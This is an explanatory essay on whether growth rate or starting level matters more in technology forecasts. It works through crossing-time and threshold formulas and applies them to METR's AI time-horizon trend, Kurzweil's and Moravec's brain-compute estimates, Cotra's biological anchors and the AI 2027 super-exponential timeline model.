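# Growth Rate or Starting Point: Which Matters More in Technology Forecasts

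## Level, growth rate and the time it takes to catch up

Forecasts of technology mostly rest on two numbers: the size of some quantity today and the speed at which it grows. The quantity can be the transistor count of a chip, the yearly sales of a product or the length of the tasks that an AI model can finish. Many forecasters hold that growth matters more than the starting point. A popular wording of that view is a classroom remark by John Ousterhout, a computer scientist at Stanford University, which circulates online as a transcript, Ousterhout's *A little bit of slope makes up for a lot of y-intercept* (2015). (The y-intercept of a line is its height where the graph begins, at time zero; the slope is its steepness.)

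Ousterhout's remark comes first on Stanford's *Thoughts for the Weekend*, a course page listing the bits of philosophy he shared in the last five minutes of his Friday lectures. He made it in January 2012 as a point about people rather than as a theorem. He said that how fast someone learns matters more than how much they know at the outset, so employers should hire for aptitude over experience. He called it "an obvious truism" that a line that starts lower than another but rises more steeply will eventually cross it.

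The claim that slope makes up for intercept is a truism because it sets no deadline. If the steeper line starts h units lower and gains d units a year on the other, it draws level after h/d years, which is finite for any d above zero. Ousterhout acknowledged this limit, saying that most people would pick the steeper line unless they expected to die before the lines met. A commenter in vvijay03's 2014 Hacker News thread of the same title illustrated the objection with a ten-mile race in which one runner averages 5:59 a mile and the other 6:00, but the slower runner starts a mile ahead. The faster runner gains one second a mile on a head start worth six minutes, so he would have to run 360 miles to draw level.

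The example of the runners is about which of two quantities is ahead at a given date. Forecasters often want to know instead when a single quantity will reach a fixed target, and the slogan makes the two questions easy to confuse. Someone else in the same thread imagined an employer who just needs a program written. "Ms. Intercept", who has the experience, delivers it in a week, while "Mr. Slope" takes six months. Mr. Slope may well be the better programmer in five years, but that doesn't affect when the program is ready.

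### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

Technologies rarely improve by a fixed number of units a year, so forecasts need more than straight lines. A quantity's level is its size at a given date, and its starting level is its size on the date the forecast begins. Its growth rate is the proportion by which it grows per unit of time, such as 50% a year. Growth at a constant rate is exponential. At 50% a year, a quantity of 100 grows to 150 after one year, 225 after two and about 338 after three. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. It stays the same under exponential growth, and at 50% a year it is 1.7 years. A quantity that doubles every six months quadruples in a year, which is a growth rate of 300%.

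On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and faster growth as a steeper one. Ousterhout's picture therefore still applies, but the vertical gap between two lines now measures doublings instead of units, which greatly favors the steeper line. A thousandfold lead is just under ten doublings, and a millionfold lead is just under twenty.

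The best-known straight line of this kind in AI forecasting tracks the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. The researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve of success against human time and found the task length at which the curve passes 50%. They chose length because, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, AI agents seem to fail at stringing many steps together more than at any single step. Because the horizon is measured in human time, it does not show how long a model works.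 *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of new results, reports that agents work several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 110 minutes, nearly twelve doublings later. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through all their models and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days. But equal proportional increases need not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found the tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI models than the tenfold jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

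### The crossing time

The crossing time is how long a smaller, faster-growing quantity needs to equal a larger, slower-growing one. Let the leader start at level L and grow at rate a, and let the rival start at a lower level S and grow at a faster rate b. After t years the leader stands at L × e^(at) and the rival at S × e^(bt). At the crossing these are equal, so L/S = e^((b − a)t), and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

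t = ln(L/S) / (b − a)

or, in words, the logarithm of the initial ratio divided by the difference in growth rates. The formula needs continuous rates, which are ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the doubling time, and not everyday yearly percentages.

Take a rival 1,000 times smaller than the leader. It doubles every 6 months and the leader every 12. The continuous rates are 1.39 and 0.69 a year, the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, and 6.91 divided by 0.69 is 10 years. A check without logarithms: each year the leader doubles and the rival quadruples, so the gap halves, and ten halvings bring a ratio of 1,024 down to 1. By then the leader has grown about a thousandfold and the rival about a millionfold. (A forecaster who puts in the yearly percentages, 300 minus 100, gets three and a half years, which is badly wrong.)

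Other cases follow in the same way. The table gives the crossing time in years against a leader that doubles every 12 months.

| Initial lead | Rival doubles every 11 months | Every 9 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 37 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 times | 110 | 30 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 times | 219 | 60 | 20 | 6.6 |

Raising the lead from a thousandfold to a millionfold doubles the time a rival needs to catch up, while lengthening the rival's doubling time from 6 months to 9 triples it. In this sense, the slogan that growth rate matters more than starting point is right about exponential growth. It is less right about linear growth, where a lead a thousand times as large takes a thousand times as long to close.

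The left-hand column also shows how unreliable a small advantage in growth rate is. The crossing time depends on the difference between two growth rates, and a modest error in either rate can be a large error in the difference. Suppose the leader in the worked case doubles every 8 months instead of every 12. It then doubles one and a half times a year against the rival's two, so the difference halves and the crossing moves from 10 years away to 20. An error in the starting levels alone would cause the same delay only if the forecaster had underestimated the lead by a factor of a thousand.

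All this assumes that both growth rates stay constant and that neither depends on the level. The assumption fails if growth is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises, or if growth stops at a ceiling. It fails even in the classroom version because, as one Hacker News commenter pointed out, an experienced colleague makes everyone else learn faster, so one person's intercept raises other people's slopes.

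### The threshold date

A fixed target behaves like a leader whose growth rate is zero, and the algebra gets simpler. A quantity that starts at level S and doubles every D years stands at S × 2^(T/D) after T years. It reaches the target M when

T = D × log2(M/S)

where log2(M/S) is the number of doublings still to go. The threshold date lies T years after the start of the forecast.

A forecast can be off by years, even when every input is correct, if it confuses the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current level with the time it needs to catch up with the leader. The rival in the worked case needs ten doublings to reach the leader's current level, which takes 5 years at 6 months per doubling. It needs 10 years to catch up with the leader, because the leader keeps improving during that time.

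METR's target is a time horizon of 167 hours, a month of human working time. Reaching it from o3's 110 minutes requires a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that would take 3.7 years, until the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate is somewhat later, in mid-2029. They fit their trend line to all the models, and o3 is above it, so their forecast in effect starts from a lower level.

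Now suppose that the starting level is wrong, and that the true figure is smaller by a factor F. The number of doublings still to go rises by log2 F, and the threshold date moves back by

D × log2 F

A tenfold error in the time horizon shifts the forecast date by 3.3 doublings, or 1.9 years at 207 days per doubling, whether the target is a week of work or a century. Kwa and colleagues rely on this when they write that, even if their measurements are off by a factor of 10, the trend still leads in under a decade to AI agents that can do a large fraction of the software tasks that now take people days or weeks.

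An error in the level shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount, but an error in the doubling time has a larger effect on longer forecasts, because it applies to every remaining doubling. If D is 20% longer than the forecaster believed, T is 20% longer too. That adds about nine months to a forecast of 3.7 years and four years to a forecast of 20 years.

It follows that neither error is always the larger. An error of a factor F in the level costs log2 F doublings. A proportional error ε in the doubling time costs ε times the number of doublings remaining. The two cost the same when the number remaining is

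log2 F / ε

and beyond that distance the doubling time is the thing to worry about. Figures for F and ε exist in the case of METR's trend. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With those figures the balance falls at 12 doublings. The step from o3 to a month of work is only 6.5 doublings, so at that distance the less reliable level would cost a forecaster more (about eight months) than the doubling time (at most four and a half).

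That 10% understates the uncertainty in the slope, since it reflects only doubts about how long people take. The 95% confidence interval that Kwa and colleagues give for their doubling time, 166 to 240 days, is roughly 19% either way. With an error of that size, the slope and the starting point matter equally at a little over six doublings, which is almost exactly the distance in question. So in the forecast for which people most often quote the slogan, neither matters clearly more. Kwa and colleagues say they trust the slope more than any single model's horizon, but errors in the slope still have a larger effect when the target is far off.

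In a January 2026 revision, by contrast, the change in growth rate mattered more than the change in level. When it introduced a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) raised its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, by 11% and lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Opus 4.5 was about five doublings short of a month of work. The higher level brings the date of reaching that threshold forward by about two weeks, while the shorter doubling time brings it forward by 20 days per doubling, or about 100 days in all.

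### Where the rate dominates and where the level does

The growth rate matters more than the level when many doublings remain and each is short, because an error in the rate accumulates with every doubling, while an error in the level shifts the forecast date only slightly. In a note on the limits of the time horizon, METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This elevenfold range is very imprecise as a measurement, but at 89 days per doubling it corresponds to only ten months of growth. The note's author, also a main author on the original paper, accordingly thinks the slope of the trend and the date of a one-month horizon mattered most, rather than the exact horizon of any one model.

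The same error in the level matters more as the target gets nearer. From a horizon of 16 hours, a month of work is 3.4 doublings away, so an error of a factor of 2.3 in the level is more than a third of the remaining distance. The level has also become hardest to measure around this point. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues returned to the problem in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

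When growth is slow, the level matters more for a different reason. At 2.3% a year a quantity takes 30 years to double, so an eightfold gap, which is three doublings, equals 90 years of growth. The doubling time multiplies both kinds of error, so the balance between them stays the same. But a gap that a fast-growing technology closes in a year or two now lasts longer than any forecast someone could act on, so whoever starts ahead stays ahead in practice.

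The level also dominates when the forecast period ends before the crossing time. In the worked case, the rival is still 31 times smaller than the leader after 5 years, halfway to the crossing. A forecaster who looked only at the starting levels would correctly predict which one is ahead at any point in the first nine years.

A fixed target can also end a race before the faster grower catches up. Suppose the rival starts at 1 and the leader at 1,000, with doubling times of 6 and 12 months as before, and the first to reach 100,000 wins. The leader gets there in 6.6 years and the rival in 8.3. If the target is 10 million instead, the rival gets there in 11.6 years and the leader in 13.3. The rival overtakes the leader at a level of about one million, so it wins only if the target is higher than that.

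## The case for the growth rate: a wrong starting point costs only a few years

Many forecasters who put the growth rate first are predicting when a technology will reach a distant target that they can estimate only roughly. For decades the usual target in AI was the computing power of the human brain. The critic Edward Rothstein pressed the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil about it in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), a discussion in the magazine *Partisan Review*. Rothstein was willing to grant that innovation keeps speeding up, but he suspected that the brain was many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intricate than Kurzweil thought, and that a machine to match it would therefore come later, if at all.

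Kurzweil replied that if his estimate was off by a factor of a thousand, the date would move by 9 years. A factor of a million would move it by 17 years, and a factor of a billion by 26. He considered even 26 years a small shift, so his case did not depend on the estimate being accurate, though he thought experiments in copying the behavior of neurons had confirmed it.

### The doubling time behind Kurzweil's figures

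Kurzweil gave no doubling time in his reply, but his three figures imply one between 10.2 and 10.5 months. A factor of a thousand is 10.0 doublings, a million is 19.9 and a billion is 29.9. Only doubling times in that range give 9, 17 and 26 years for these after rounding.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. By his reading, it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He believed that the growth rate was itself rising, so it was consistent for him to expect slightly shorter doublings than any in his data. In fact, they got longer. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing a later forecast in *Biological Anchors* (2022), wrote that the price of computing halved about every 2.5 years, and more like every 3 to 4 years just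 before 2020.

The table shows how many years each error costs at these rates.

| Doubling time | Thousandfold error | Millionfold error | Billionfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4 months (Kurzweil's reply) | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| 12 months (Kurzweil's figure for 2001) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 18 months (Moore's law in its popular form) | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 2.5 years (the longer-run price trend) | 25 | 50 | 75 |
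| 3.5 years (shortly before 2020) | 35 | 70 | 105 |

Kurzweil was right that even an enormous error delays a forecast by a fixed number of doublings. Whether that delay is "only a few years" depends on how long each doubling takes. In 2001 he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain, which he estimated at 2 × 10^16 operations a second, in 2023. If that estimate were a thousand times too low, the date would move to 2032 at the rate in his reply, or to 2048 at 2.5 years per doubling. Even 2048 is too early at the slower rate, because the 2023 date also assumed fast doublings.

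### A factor of ten in METR's time horizons

METR's researchers reason in the same way about a smaller, tenfold error, which shifts their forecast by about two years. In the March 2025 version of the paper, they also compared an error in the level with an error in the rate. OpenAI's model o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of a month of work. At 218 days per doubling, reaching a month would take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

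This comparison overstates how much the rate mattered in practice, because a twofold error is much more likely in the level than in the rate. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, puts the usual error bars on a model's horizon at about a factor of 2 in each direction. The researchers thought doublings were unlikely to take much longer than 8 months. If each of eight doublings took 8 months instead of 218 days, the forecast date would be 0.6 years later, the same delay that halving the horizon causes.

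An error of a factor of 10 is plausible, because METR's own results contain gaps of about that size. On issues from one of METR's internal code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the maintainers' times set the length of every task, horizons would be 5 to 18 times shorter and the forecast date would be 16 to 29 months later. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens horizons about fivefold, which adds another 16 months. The gaps between fields are larger. Kwa cites a follow-up that found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software, which is three to four years of growth if both horizons double every 7 months.

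Considerable uncertainty about early models also has little effect on the slope. Kwa writes that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. That sixfold difference is 2.6 doublings, at the early end of a line that covers about twelve. If GPT-2 and o3 were the only models on the chart, using 3 seconds instead of 0.5 would lengthen the doubling time only from 5.4 months to 6.7. With the other models in the fit, the change is smaller.

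Kwa's defense works for errors that affect all models equally or that scatter at random. An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. Kwa thinks even this would not change the long-run doubling time much, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But he relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that the human times for most of the longer tasks are only estimates, so a systematic error in them could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

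### When it pays to start late

If growth is fast enough, people can even finish a job sooner by starting it later. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked this out, half in jest, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and asked when an astronomer with a big calculation should wait before buying a computer.

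Suppose a job would take N months on today's machine. Its owner waits s months, buys a new machine that is 2^(s/18) times as fast, and starts. The job finishes after

T = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months. Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term and shortens the second. The rate at which T changes with s is

1 − (ln 2 / 18) × N × 2^(−s/18)

When s is zero, this is negative only if N is greater than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. So anyone with a job shorter than 26 months should start it at once, while with a longer job some delay pays. Setting the expression to zero gives the best wait:

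s = 26 × ln(N/26)

By then the computer is N/26 times as fast, so the job takes 26 months whatever its original size. A job of 41.2 months finishes about three months earlier if its owner waits a year before starting. A job of 100 years finishes in ten and a half years, including more than eight years of waiting.

As in Kurzweil's reply, underestimating the job adds little time. Under the best plan, ten times as much work delays the finish by 26 × ln 10, or 60 months, which is again 3.3 doubling times. Without growth, the job would take ten times as long.

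Waiting helps only if computers keep improving. If they had stopped improving when the owner of the 41.2-month job began his year off, he would have finished after 53 months instead of 41. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the rule but cautions that Moore's law "is not a law but an extrapolation" that will fail at some point. Slower growth also raises the threshold. If computers take 2.5 years to double in speed, only jobs longer than 43 months gain from a delay.

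### Moravec's forecast

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the same kind of extrapolation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated how much computation the retina performs, scaled that up to the whole brain, and got 10^13 operations a second. He then projected the growth of computing power forward to find when machines would reach that figure, and expected a supercomputer that fast by 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, discusses the forecast in Yudkowsky (2021), *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written as an imaginary dialogue. He considers the hardware prediction nearly perfect, since by his account such a supercomputer existed in 2008.

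The brain estimate also held up fairly well. A later forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, used 10^15 operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. That difference is 6.6 doublings, or less than seven years at one doubling a year. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec defends himself this way. He doubts that he is off by three orders of magnitude, and says even that would be "just 10 years of Moore's Law". But human-level AI had not arrived by 2010, or by 2017, the date that follows from Cotra's figure.

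Moravec probably never gave 2010 as a date for human-level AI. His defenders point out that *Mind Children* puts human equivalence about 40 years off, around 2028. In the book he expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to do so by 2030. The two machines differ in price by a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. At the 18 months per doubling that Moravec's dates imply, the choice of machine alone moves the forecast by 20 years. A forecaster who is unsure which computer counts could therefore get the starting level wrong by far more than a few years of growth.

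Yudkowsky's main objection doesn't depend on the date. He argues that when human-level AI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs at each stage of that knowledge. Moravec had a graph of only the first. He estimated how much computation the brain uses, but the brain is evolution's design, and engineers will use some other design.

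Yudkowsky illustrates this with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once a computer can draw 20 watts. He thinks computation seems a more sensible basis for the comparison only because people know less about how brains and AI systems use it. Widening the forecast to 2000–2020 doesn't help, because the range still centers on a number that has no clear connection to the arrival of human-level AI.

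Alexander illustrates the mistake with a parody. A Victorian scientist wonders when people will build ships that travel through space. He notices that the moon does so, and decides that ships will too once they are as big as the moon. In 1858 the largest ship is about 200 meters long, the length of ships doubles every 18 years, and he takes the moon to be 350,000 meters across. Ships need 10.8 doublings to reach that size, so he predicts spaceships in 2052.

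His figure for the size of the moon is ten times too small. Correcting it adds 3.3 doublings, or 60 years, and moves the forecast to 2112. The first person flew in space in 1961, so the more accurate figure makes the forecast worse. The Victorian could correctly claim that a tenfold error in the moon's size changes the date by only 60 years, but the moon's size has no bearing on when people reach space.

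In *Singularity missed*, Piekniewski (2024) similarly complains that defenders of Kurzweil's chart move the labels for animal brains by a year or two but never ask whether brains belong on a chart of computers at all. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match an insect's brain in 2001. Piekniewski notes that the drones over Ukraine were still remotely controlled in 2024, so he counts a delay of at least 23 years. Drones are weak evidence, since armies may have other reasons to keep a human pilot. And when Piekniewski adds the same delay to the date for human brains and gets the late 2040s, he himself accepts the chart and corrects only the level at which it places brains.

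### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra tried to repair Moravec's method in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Moravec had counted only the computation needed to run a mind, so she counted the computation needed to train one. A machine that performs 10^13 operations a second completes about 3 × 10^20 in a year, while a typical estimate in Cotra's report for training a human-level system is 10^33. The gap between them is more than 41 doublings, or four decades at one doubling a year. So if Moravec's omission counts as an error in the level, exponential growth does not make that error small.

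Cotra treats computing power as the key bottleneck, so she uses it as a proxy for the date, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute. She estimated the computing needed for training from several "biological anchors". The estimates ranged from 10^24 operations, based on the data of one human lifetime, to 10^41, based on the whole of evolution. Four other anchors fell in between, one based on the size of the genome and three on brain-sized neural networks with shorter or longer tasks to learn. She then estimated how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would need less of it, and how much companies would spend. Weighing the anchors together, she arrived at a median date of 2052.

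The lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude. Yet when Alexander changed the weights and several other inputs in 2022, the median moved only to about 2065, though some of his changes partly offset each other. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological number. He expected engineers to reach human-level AI by a method that used computation quite differently, and he doubted that a scaled-up version of existing language models would get much beyond GPT-3, the leading model of 2020.

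Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the anchors serve as a rough upper limit and need not identify the right route. He argued that by the time people can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, someone will probably have built human-level AI that way or in a cheaper one. He had made the same case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he accepted most of the specific criticisms of the method but still found it useful. He also thought Moravec's forecast was impressive. By his reading it pointed to 2010–2020, and most people at the time would have said that human-level AI was nowhere close.

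This is a good reply to the charge that the wrong measure makes the anchors worthless. If brute force works at all, a method that needs less compute only brings the date forward, which is consistent with an upper limit. But an upper limit gives only a year before which human-level AI will probably arrive, so we can't use it to work out, as Kurzweil did, how many years an error in the brain estimate would move the arrival date.

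By early 2026 the brute-force route had done better than Yudkowsky expected. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander argues that more computing power and better algorithms had driven progress much as Cotra assumed, without a new paradigm. He also finds that dropping all but the most plausible anchor hardly changes her result. Her date looked about 20 years too late because her growth rate was too low. She had in effect expected the computing power available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Alexander cites John Crox's analysis of Epoch AI data, which found 10.7-fold growth.

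A simple sum shows how much that matters. Alexander puts the distance at about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant growth, that takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold, so the wrong rate costs about ten years. At Cotra's rate, an anchor would have to be too high by a factor of roughly 300,000 to cost as much. (Her published date is later than this sum suggests, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.)

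Most of the error was in algorithms. Cotra assumed they would improve by about 30% a year, while a later estimate put the rate at 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lowered that rate because she expected slower progress on a harder task, but later research found that progress is faster where more room for improvement remains. She had warned that she spent less time on this part than on any other. So her forecast is good evidence that the growth rate can matter more than the starting point, but it gives little reason to trust a forecast because its starting point hardly matters.

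The revised date is still a forecast. With the newer figures, Crox's version of a related model gives 2030, and Alexander acknowledges that the anchors may have landed near the right value by luck. In *Open Thread 422*, he passed on a reason to suspect this from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had judged AI algorithms about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Yet at Cotra's own rate of algorithmic progress, which halves the compute needed every two to three years, algorithms would become about 250 times more efficient in 20 years. An estimate that would barely have changed over that time can't have measured the state of AI algorithms in 2020.

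METR's factor of 10 has a similar limit. It covers errors that make every horizon too long or every horizon too short, but not tasks whose length is a poor guide to their difficulty. Kwa gives an example from SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of freelance programming jobs. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and Kwa doesn't know why. He adds that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human work requires collaboration. An AI model could therefore reach a time horizon of a month and still be unable to do a month of an employee's job. A forecaster couldn't work out how much longer that would take from the formula for converting a wrong level into years.

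## The case that accelerating growth makes the starting point irrelevant

Under exponential growth, an error in the starting level changes the number of doublings needed by a fixed amount, and every doubling takes equally long. If each doubling is shorter than the last, the extra ones add less time. If they shorten fast enough, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and a forecaster can start almost anywhere and still arrive at nearly the same date. A widely read 2025 forecast of AI progress behaved this way, and one of its authors later agreed with critics that it shouldn't have.

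### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programmers' work in early 2027 and surpass people at every intellectual task within about a year. To show that the early 2027 date was plausible, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They meant a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

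The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizons, at 80% success instead of the usual 50%. The forecast starts at 15 minutes, the horizon of the best model METR had tested, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years of working time, and Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would do. (In their other method, which Lifland trusted more, the same curve covers only part of the way and so matters less.)

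They didn't commit themselves to one shape of growth. Lifland gave exponential growth a probability of 45%, super-exponential growth another 45%, and growth that slows down the remaining 10%. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the super-exponential runs of the simulation, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.05 months and the third 3.65. The first n doublings together take

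4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n)

months. As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches 45 months without ever passing it. In general, if the first doubling takes T and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the blow-up date comes after a time of

T / α

which here is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Counted from March 2025, that is December 2028.

The table compares this curve with exponential growth from the same start. Horizons are in working time, at 2,000 hours a year.

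| Doublings | Time horizon reached | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 months | 45 | 29.3 |
| 15 | 4 years | 67.5 | 35.7 |
| 20 | 131 years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 30 | 134,000 years | 135 | 43.1 |

The target hardly matters on the accelerating curve. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, but the curve reaches it less than eight months later. If the doubling time stayed constant, the gap would be well over two years. Lifland's 80% range for his threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years, and the curve reaches even those two extremes only 13 months apart.

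Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland on episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), suggested that close to the blow-up date, raising the target a thousandfold adds only a few seconds. Lifland replied that it depends on how strong the acceleration is. With the 2025 figures, a target a thousand times his ten years would take another five months to reach.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

Peter Johnson, who examined the code soon after publication, reported that the output barely depended on the length of task that AI systems can do today. He traced this mainly to the shrinking doublings, which limit the accelerating runs to ten times the first doubling time. Since those runs finish early and make up 40–45% of the total, they largely determine every percentile from about the 5th to the 50th. The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, which shortens the runs further.

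A Reddit user called mambo-12345 tried an extreme version of the test, lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a level at which an AI system couldn't do anything. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

The median forecast moved from 2027 to 2035, and Lifland at first cited shifts of this size as evidence that the model was responding to the starting point. But the shifts come from the runs in which doubling times don't shrink. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes 36 doublings, which add 13.5 years at 4.5 months each, before any speed-up from AI research. Slightly more than half of the runs are delayed by most of that time, so the median falls among the fastest of them. In the accelerating runs, the change adds only months. Another commenter thought it unreasonable for a model to give such a weak system a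 10% chance of becoming a superhuman coder within a year.

The Reddit test prompted a longer study by a blogger who works as a computational physicist. There titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned the verbal rule about doublings into an equation for the horizon H after t months. With the model's figures it comes to

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

where the exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9. After 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. Beyond that the bracket is negative, and a negative number raised to a fractional power is a complex number. When titotal asked for the horizon in 2030, the answer was −2542 − 11372i.

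A formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation until then, as titotal accepted. The simulation also stops using the curve once it reaches the threshold. But titotal wanted evidence for such an unusual curve, because the blow-up date depends on neither the start nor the target. A forecaster could begin at a nanosecond, aim for a trillion years and still reach it before the end of 2029.

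The blow-up date depends entirely on the first doubling time and on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% range for the first doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the date anywhere from 25 to 90 months away. They gave no range for the 10% shortening, and titotal found no explanation of why they had chosen it. If each doubling were 8% shorter than the last instead of 10%, the blow-up date would come after 56 months instead of 45. That small change adds more time than starting from 15 nanoseconds does. This is therefore an extreme case of growth mattering more than the starting point, but it depends on a 10% figure that nobody had measured.

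Super-exponential growth makes the starting level irrelevant only if the doublings shrink so fast that their total length is finite. Titotal also fitted METR's data with a curve on which the growth rate rises by the same amount each year. Its doublings get shorter too, but their total length has no limit. This curve matched the data about as well as a fitted version of the AI 2027 curve, but it gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, when the AI 2027 curve was already infinite. With titotal's fitted values, starting 36 doublings lower would delay a target 15 doublings away by almost nine years.

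### Why later doublings might be easier

Lifland and Jurkovic mainly argued that long tasks may need few skills that slightly shorter ones don't. For people, they wrote, the step in difficulty from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two days. Lifland later explained that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks mostly means learning many separate things, whereas a system that can do a hundred-year task must already be good at planning, breaking a problem into parts and correcting its own mistakes, and needs little else for a 500-year task. These abilities also help with many kinds of work, and a long task uses them repeatedly, so a small improvement in them has a large effect.

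Elsewhere, AI 2027 guesses that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each step is about six doublings, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so titotal agreed that the guess fits the 10% rule, but it may still be wrong. Language models learn from huge numbers of examples, and far more examples and tutorials exist for short tasks than for long ones. Titotal argued that an amateur who copies code from tutorials could probably finish a one-week job, but a one-year job takes someone with years of experience. Titotal admitted to having no experience of AI laboratories and asked for an actual measure of difficulty. Without one, both sides were relying on intuition about tasks that no AI system had yet done.

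Another argument for accelerating growth is that exponential growth can never produce an infinite time horizon. If AI systems become better than people at tasks of every length, their horizon will be infinite, because their success rate won't drop below 50% or 80% at any length. If AI developers reach that point with a finite amount of computing power and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

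This is the only one of the arguments that requires an infinite value, and titotal pointed out that the 2025 document did not fully endorse it. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted that METR measures how often a model succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. As long as success becomes rarer on longer tasks, the horizon stays finite, even if it is very large. Titotal also objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means doing tasks that would take a person forever.

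Lifland has since argued for the infinite horizon with more confidence. He and his colleagues now say a system has an infinite horizon if it can reliably do everything people can do, at least as quickly and efficiently. This definition answers titotal's literal reading, since such a system needn't finish an endless task. Kwa, in his January 2026 note for METR, also considers the infinite horizon a good argument that growth will eventually become super-exponential. But the argument doesn't show when that will happen. The horizon could keep doubling at a steady pace until it was years long, and only then start doubling faster.

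Lifland thinks a sudden turn of that kind is less likely than a gradual one. If the turn is gradual, the curve of success against task length should flatten as AI systems get better at long tasks in particular. In the AXRP interview, he said this didn't seem to be happening yet.

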